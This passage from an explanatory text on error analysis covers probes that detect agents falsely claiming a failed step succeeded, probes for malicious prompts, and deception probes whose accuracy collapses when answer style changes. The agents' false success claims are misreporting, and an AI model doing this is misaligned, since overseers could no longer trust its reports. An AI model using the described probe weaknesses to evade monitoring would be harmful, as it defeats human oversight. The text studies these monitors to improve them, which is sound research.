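| decider-4b | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Kev-4B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| decider-12b | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.16 |

When every record claims success, AUC falls by 0.08 to 0.12 for the outputs and by at most 0.03 for the probes. A new threshold can't fix the output score's ranking, which is close to random. Even with the best threshold, the output score's balanced accuracy was 59 to 63 percent, compared with 71 to 73 percent for the probe. A text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.59 over all cases, well below the probes' 0.77 to 0.80.

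The study also tested probes in a simulated household and on a shopping site, where they had AUCs of 1.00. A text-only classifier matched them, because failures there leave obvious traces such as the message "Nothing happens." The gap in those settings shows that the model's output does not reflect plain evidence of failure, but the failures can be detected without activations.

In live tests, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used the probe to veto decisions that assumed a failed step had worked. They made 30 percent of actions fail silently in the household and on the shopping site. In the household, the probe's vetoes raised task success from 42.5 to 61.2 percent, but random vetoes at a similar rate raised it to 58.2 percent because retrying was nearly always right. On the shopping site, the probe's vetoes raised success from 8.5 to 13.5 percent, while random vetoes lowered it to 4.5 percent.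 A probe fitted to prepared cases instead of the agent's own lowered success there to 2.5 percent.

Fine-tuning can move the information into the output. After training on matched phone cases, decider-4b's output had an AUC of 0.84 on cases where success was claimed, compared with 0.74 for a probe on the original model. That training did not help on the shopping site. Fine-tuning and probing both need labelled cases from the target setting, but a probe needs fewer and leaves the model unchanged.

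### Decodable information and used information

A successful probe shows that activations contain information about a label in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but not that the model's output depends on it. Suppose a model's last layer held just two numbers, v and u. The value of v is 1 for valid conclusions and −1 for invalid ones, and the model answers "yes" whenever u is above zero. A probe could read validity perfectly from v, but changing v would never change the answer. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and the model may have computed some of them for other purposes, such as predicting later words.

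Unlike other internal signals, the logit margin determines the answer in a forced choice. If the margin ranks valid conclusions above invalid ones, information that separates them has reached the output, even if a badly placed threshold keeps the answers from showing it. To test whether the output depends on any other internal signal, the analyst has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

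Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used activation patching. They ran decider-4b on two matched cases, copied one layer's activations at the answer position from one case to the other, and measured how much of the difference in output this reproduced. In the phone cases, patching layer 24 of 32 reproduced 60 percent of the screen's effect but only 25 percent of the claim's. By layer 30, the figure for the claim was 62 percent. Information about the screen thus reaches the answer position before the claim's influence does.

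The screen influences the output only slightly. Without an explicit claim of success, a screen showing that the step had worked raised the log probability of declaring the task complete by an average of 0.05, which multiplies the probability by about 1.05. Adding a false claim raised the log probability by 0.80, which more than doubles the probability. The patching percentages are shares of these unequal effects, calculated only for pairs in which the change made a noticeable difference.

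Patching also replaces all the activations at one position, so it can't show that the output uses the particular combination that the probe reads. Steering, which shifts the activations in a chosen direction, is a more direct test. On a set of artificial cases with false claims of success, steering at the answer position raised the model's accuracy from 48 percent to at most 70 percent, still below the probe's 89 percent.

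None of the other probe studies here shows in this way that the model uses the information its probe reads. Ashuach et al. and Choo et al. both leave such experiments to future work. Liu et al. point out that a failed probe is also inconclusive, because the model may use information that the probe cannot read.

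## From a list of errors to a tested explanation

A list of errors usually suggests a reason for them. If 14 of the message filter's 20 most confident false positives are sarcastic, the analyst will suspect that the filter mistakes sarcasm for abuse. As in the earlier example of song lyrics, that count is weak evidence until the analyst knows how common sarcasm is among the messages the filter handles correctly.

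### Testing a suspected cause

After correcting any label errors, the analyst can test the suspicion in four steps:

1. Define the feature precisely enough that another person would mark the same messages.
2. Mark it in all the messages, including those the filter got right.
3. Compare the error rates with and without the feature.
4. On fresh messages, change only that feature and run the filter again.

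The first step, grouping the errors, is hard to do consistently. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) asked ten people who had built question-answering systems to recreate the error group "imprecise answer boundaries" from a published analysis. One participant counted answers that were off by at most two words at either end, while another counted answers that overlapped heavily with the correct one. The participants were confident that they had matched the original group, but their versions covered from 13.8 to 45.2 percent of all errors.

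For the second and third steps, suppose that 24 of the filter's 40 false positives on clean messages are sarcastic, 14 in the top 20 and 10 in the rest. What this means depends on the 760 harmless messages that the filter let through:

| | If sarcasm is common | If sarcasm is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic messages among the 760 | 456 | 56 |
| FPR on sarcastic messages | 24/480 = 5% | 24/80 = 30% |
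| FPR on other messages | 16/320 = 5% | 16/720 = 2.2% |

In the first case, sarcasm makes no difference to the FPR, and the list contains many sarcastic messages only because they are common on the site. In the second, the FPR is 28 percentage points higher for sarcastic messages, with a 95 percent interval of about 18 to 38 points.

That interval is too optimistic, because the analyst thought of sarcasm after reading some of these same errors. The analyst therefore needs to measure the difference again on new messages.

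Even a difference that holds up may come from something that accompanies sarcasm, such as a political topic. Suppose the site collects 100 new harmless, sarcastic messages, and an editor writes two versions of each, one that makes the same point plainly and one that is reworded but still sarcastic. The filter flags 28 of the originals, 25 of the sarcastic rewrites and 8 of the plain ones. Because any rewording changes some decisions, the sarcastic rewrites serve as the control, and the estimated effect of sarcasm is 25 − 8 = 17 points rather than 28 − 8 = 20. If the filter flagged 19 messages only in their sarcastic version and 2 only in their plain one, the interval is about 9 to 25 points. The FPR on the plain rewrites, 8 percent, is still above the 2.2 percent for other harmless messages, so the topic may matter as well.

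Wu and colleagues studied the errors of BiDAF, a system that answers questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia paragraph. Several participants believed that it was easily distracted by other names or numbers of the same kind as the answer. In 192 of its errors (5.7 percent), the wrong answer was of the same kind as the right one. But BiDAF was right 79 percent of the time when the paragraph contained such a distractor, compared with 80 percent for all questions whose answer was a name, number or date. The participants who had believed it was easily distracted dropped or revised that belief.

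That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 80 percent includes questions with distractors. If nine in ten questions had a distractor, accuracy on the rest would be about 89 percent.

Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrong answer in each of the 192 paragraphs with a meaningless symbol. BiDAF switched to the right answer in 91 cases, switched to another wrong answer in 56, and still selected the same place in 45. They conclude that distractors caused many of these errors. However, replacing a wrong answer removes the system's first choice, whatever led to that choice. Repeating the test on errors where the wrong answer was of a different kind from the right one would show how often the replacement alone leads to the right answer.

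### Grouping errors automatically

An analyst can only test features that somebody has thought of. Automatic methods search for groups of items with many errors, but a person still has to work out what the items in each group have in common.

In 2021, Singla, Nushi and colleagues, in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, did this for images with decision trees, which split items into groups by asking whether a feature is above or below some value. They described each group by two numbers:

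error rate = errors in the group / items in the group

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

When sarcasm is rare, the filter's sarcastic messages have an error rate of 30 percent and coverage of 60 percent. A tiny group can have a high error rate but low coverage, while a group containing every item has full coverage but gives the analyst no information.

The procedure works on one class at a time:

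1. Collect all images with a given label to study misses, or all images with a given prediction to study false positives.
2. Run them through a separate network, trained to resist attacks, and use its internal values as features. In such networks, people can more easily see what a feature responds to.
3. Keep the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the classifier was wrong.
4. Fit a tree with at most three levels of splits to predict the errors.
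5. Keep groups whose error rate is more than 10 points above the overall rate and whose coverage is above 20 percent. (Both thresholds are adjustable.)
6. Show a person the images that activate the feature most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted.

On ImageNet photographs of purses, a standard classifier was wrong 30.9 percent of the time. When a feature that seemed to respond to buckles was weak, the error rate was 41.8 percent, and this group contained 64 percent of the errors. These figures imply that about 47 percent of the purses were in the group and that the error rate for the rest was 21 percent, so the error rate was about twice as high when the feature was weak. The reported increase of 10.9 points is smaller than the difference between the two groups because it compares the weak-feature group with all purses. When the classifier predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback", a dog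 breed, it was wrong 32 percent of the time if a collar feature was weak and 16 percent otherwise.

The tree searches many features and cut-offs for a large difference, so these increases are subject to the same selection bias as the drop in the hardest condition. Singla and colleagues also used ImageNet's training images, which number 1,300 per class instead of 50. A classifier's errors on its training images may differ from its errors on new ones.

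They call their analysis correlational, meaning that a feature linked to errors may not cause them. For example, a purse photographed from behind may show no buckle but be hard to recognise for other reasons. It also wasn't always clear what a feature meant. Fourteen machine learning practitioners tried the method on two classes each, and four of them could describe the features for only one of their classes. One feature, for example, seemed to combine sky and wires.

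Researchers call the search for such groups slice discovery. A slice is a set of items that share something a person could describe. Domino, a method from 2022, groups pictures that have similar content and on which the classifier makes similar mistakes, then retrieves a description that matches each group. It uses CLIP, a network that places pictures and captions in a common space. Spotlight looks for dense regions of a classifier's internal space where the loss is high.

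### What people conclude from the groups

A slice is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people do, using 15 computer science students and a network that detects objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 pictures and, for each set, described the kind of picture on which the network did badly. The sets came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of errors.

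The researchers then found other pictures that fitted each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the object in general. They could test 136 of the 180 hypotheses:

| Source of the pictures | Correct hypotheses | Pictures matching the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
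| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. This advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used CLIP to find the matching pictures and Domino also relies on CLIP.

A description that fitted its slice well was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched, 60 percent of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61 percent for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the methods look for errors. They may pick out the few pictures of snowy streets on which a network failed and leave out the many on which it succeeded. The algorithm then makes the same mistake as in the sarcasm example, producing a slice with an obvious theme even though snow isn't the problem.

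People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students looked at each slice. All three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and each gave a different explanation for 30 percent.

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) bring a person into the search for groups of related errors. The program proposes an item, the person says whether it belongs to the group, and the program uses the answer to choose the next item. On a set of online comments, their best classifier identified members of one group with 85.8 percent accuracy after 250 answers, about 2 percent of those available. But that figure is hard to interpret without the accuracy of always answering "no". Annotators had also marked the groups in advance, so the experiment measures how many answers a program needs to learn to recognise a known group,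 which is easier than finding an unknown one.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, tie the explanation to the classifier's own calculation. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts with human names, such as "asymmetry" in a skin lesion, and then predict the class from those concepts. It has three steps:

1. Find the concepts whose values most affect the model's prediction on misclassified items.
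2. Group the errors by the model's scores for those concepts.
3. Describe each group by the concepts that most affect whether an item belongs to it.

Domino's descriptions come from a different network and may be unrelated to why the classifier failed. CB-SLICE can change a concept's value and measure the effect on the prediction, and it recovered known biases better than earlier methods. However, it works only on models that predict from explicit concepts. It also forms its groups from errors alone, so someone still has to count how often the model succeeds on similar items.

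### Do probes for malicious prompts read only the surface?

Researchers disagree about what probes on language models respond to, and the dispute depends on the same kinds of test. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes that separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. They argue that such probes learn surface patterns, such as typical phrasing and alarming words, instead of harmfulness.

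They first tested probes on seven models with new data. The probes were right more than 98 percent of the time on prompts from the same sources as their training data, but they caught between 0 and 30.5 percent of HarmBench, a set of malicious prompts from elsewhere. A misplaced threshold could cause some of these misses. But in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly, a set of harmless prompts. That suggests the probes also failed to rank malicious prompts above harmless ones, although AUCs would be needed to confirm it.

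They then compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers that used only counts of words and short word sequences. These classifiers were 84 to 100 percent accurate, usually above 95. The comparison used only familiar data. It shows that surface patterns are enough to do well on that data, but it can't show that the probes use them.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the prompts. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes flagged at most about 17 percent of them. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

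This shows that phrasing has a large effect on these probes. Content may matter too, since making the prompts harmless lowered the share flagged by roughly 7 to 37 points. The probes weren't tested on harmful content in ordinary phrasing. The neutralised prompts could also be odd, because the instructions given to GPT-4o suggested similar-sounding substitutes, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Rephrasing may have removed that oddness along with the sentence pattern.

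The models may still have the information that the probes fail to detect. When asked directly, three of the models recognised over 99 percent of the malicious prompts in another set, AdvBench. The probes on those models caught only 2 to 43 percent, so the readout gap was strongly negative.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (August 2026), Sandoval and Topcu reached a different result for a different target. They took three existing safety classifiers built on language models and trained probes to predict when a classifier's verdict conflicts with the policy of the organisation using it. Another language model supplied the correct answers by applying the policy. The system reverses any verdict that a probe rates as more likely wrong than right.

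To test the surface-pattern explanation, they trained the same kind of predictor on counts of words and character sequences in the text. The table gives the share of unsafe items that each version recovered after the classifier had let them through, across three classifiers and two datasets:

| Input to the predictor | Unsafe items recovered |
|---|---|
| Classifier's internal state | 29–81% |
| Classifier's confidence score | 3–70% |
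| Text surface | 7–56% |

The internal state did better than the text surface in all six comparisons, by at least 21.6 points. Sandoval and Topcu say they did not repeat the earlier experiment on malicious prompts.

The two results are compatible. A safety classifier probably catches most unsafe items with obvious warning words, so such words help least in finding the ones it misses. Telling malicious prompts from ordinary requests is much easier, and word counts can do it almost perfectly. Sandoval and Topcu show that internal states contain information about a classifier's mistakes that simple text features don't capture. A stronger text classifier might capture that information, since the safety classifier computes its internal state from the same text. They trained and tested these predictors on random splits of the same datasets, so the comparison doesn't address the objection that probes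 fail on new sources.

An experiment could settle the dispute by using one target for both kinds of input and testing on new sources and on prompts where only the content or only the phrasing had changed.

### Deception probes and writing style

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, applied a similar test to deception probes on four sizes of the language model Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie, and the probes separated honest answers from lies with an AUC of at least 0.998. Kumar then asked for answers in eight styles, including pirate speech, formal prose and sarcasm. The average AUC fell to between 0.61 and 0.76 for the three smaller models and to 0.485, no better than chance, for the largest.

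Adding four of the styles to the training data seemed to solve the problem. On the other four styles, the largest model's new probe had an average AUC of 0.983. Kumar concludes that the collapse came from narrow training data, but most of the recovery has another source. The new experiment read a different layer of the model, and there a probe trained without any added styles already reached 0.921:

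| Probe on the 27B model | Average AUC on the four held-out styles |
|---|---|
| Original layer, no added styles | 0.485 |
| New layer, no added styles | 0.921 |
| New layer, four added styles | 0.983 |

The varied training data directly added 0.062, about an eighth of the total improvement. It may also have helped indirectly, because Kumar chose the new layer while training with the added styles. Sarcasm remained the hardest held-out style, with an AUC of 0.932.

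It is also unclear whether the probe detects deception. In 29 to 41 percent of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probe detected these about as well as it detected the actual lies, with AUCs of 0.998 and 1.000 on the largest model. It may detect an intention to deceive, or only that the prompt asked for deception. Kumar considers the second more likely and notes that telling the two apart would require examples of deception that no prompt had requested.

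Simple word choice probably doesn't explain the original success, since a classifier using word counts had an AUC of only about 0.48 to 0.56. But the probe didn't detect deception in general. On a set of answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs, the largest model's probe had an AUC of 0.147, a strongly reversed ranking.

### When nobody can change the feature

An editor can remove sarcasm from a message, and a program can erase the identification codes from a scanned page, but nobody can change a patient's age without changing anything else about the patient. For age, the analyst has only the observed error rates, which several causes may explain equally well.

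The filter's results in the case where sarcasm is rare illustrate the problem. Without the rewriting test, the same counts could arise if sarcasm had no effect at all:

| Harmless messages | Political | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 24 of 60 flagged (40%) | 0 of 20 flagged |
| Not sarcastic | 16 of 40 flagged (40%) | 0 of 680 flagged |

The totals are still 24 of 80 and 16 of 720. Every false alarm is a message about politics, and the classifier does worse on sarcastic messages only because a larger share of them are political. Comparing messages on the same topic reveals this, but only if somebody has recorded the topic. Shapley values can't identify an unrecorded cause either, because they divide a gap only among the causes the analyst has listed.

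Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally across groups of people. Suppose the best any classifier can do is an error rate of 2 percent on clear messages and 30 percent on ambiguous ones. If 10 percent of one group's messages are ambiguous and 40 percent of another's are, the groups' error rates will be 4.8 and 13.2 percent. The second group does suffer more mistakes, but no change to the classifier could remove the gap without making results worse for somebody.

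Which comparison should come out equal depends on why the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues represent the possible reasons as causal graphs and derive what follows from each. For a model that doesn't use group membership as an input, the main results are:

| What differs between the groups | What should still be equal |
|---|---|
| Only the mix of inputs, with the same relation between input and label | Performance on items with the same inputs |
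| Only how common positive items are, with the same kinds of inputs within each class | FNR and FPR |
| The relation itself, or several things at once | None of the usual measures, in general |

An analyst who finds different FNRs can therefore call the difference a fault in the model only after deciding which situation applies. The data can rule out some situations, but deciding also requires knowing how the inputs and labels were produced.

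How items enter the test set can also create a difference. Suppose the filter flags 5 percent of harmless messages, sarcastic or not, but the test set contains only messages that users reported. If users report 40 percent of the sarcastic messages that the filter flags and 5 percent of all other messages, the measured FPR will be about 30 percent for sarcastic messages and 5 percent for the rest. A larger sample of reported messages would give the same false result with a narrower interval. To correct this error, the analyst would need to know how users decide what to report, or to label a random sample of all messages.
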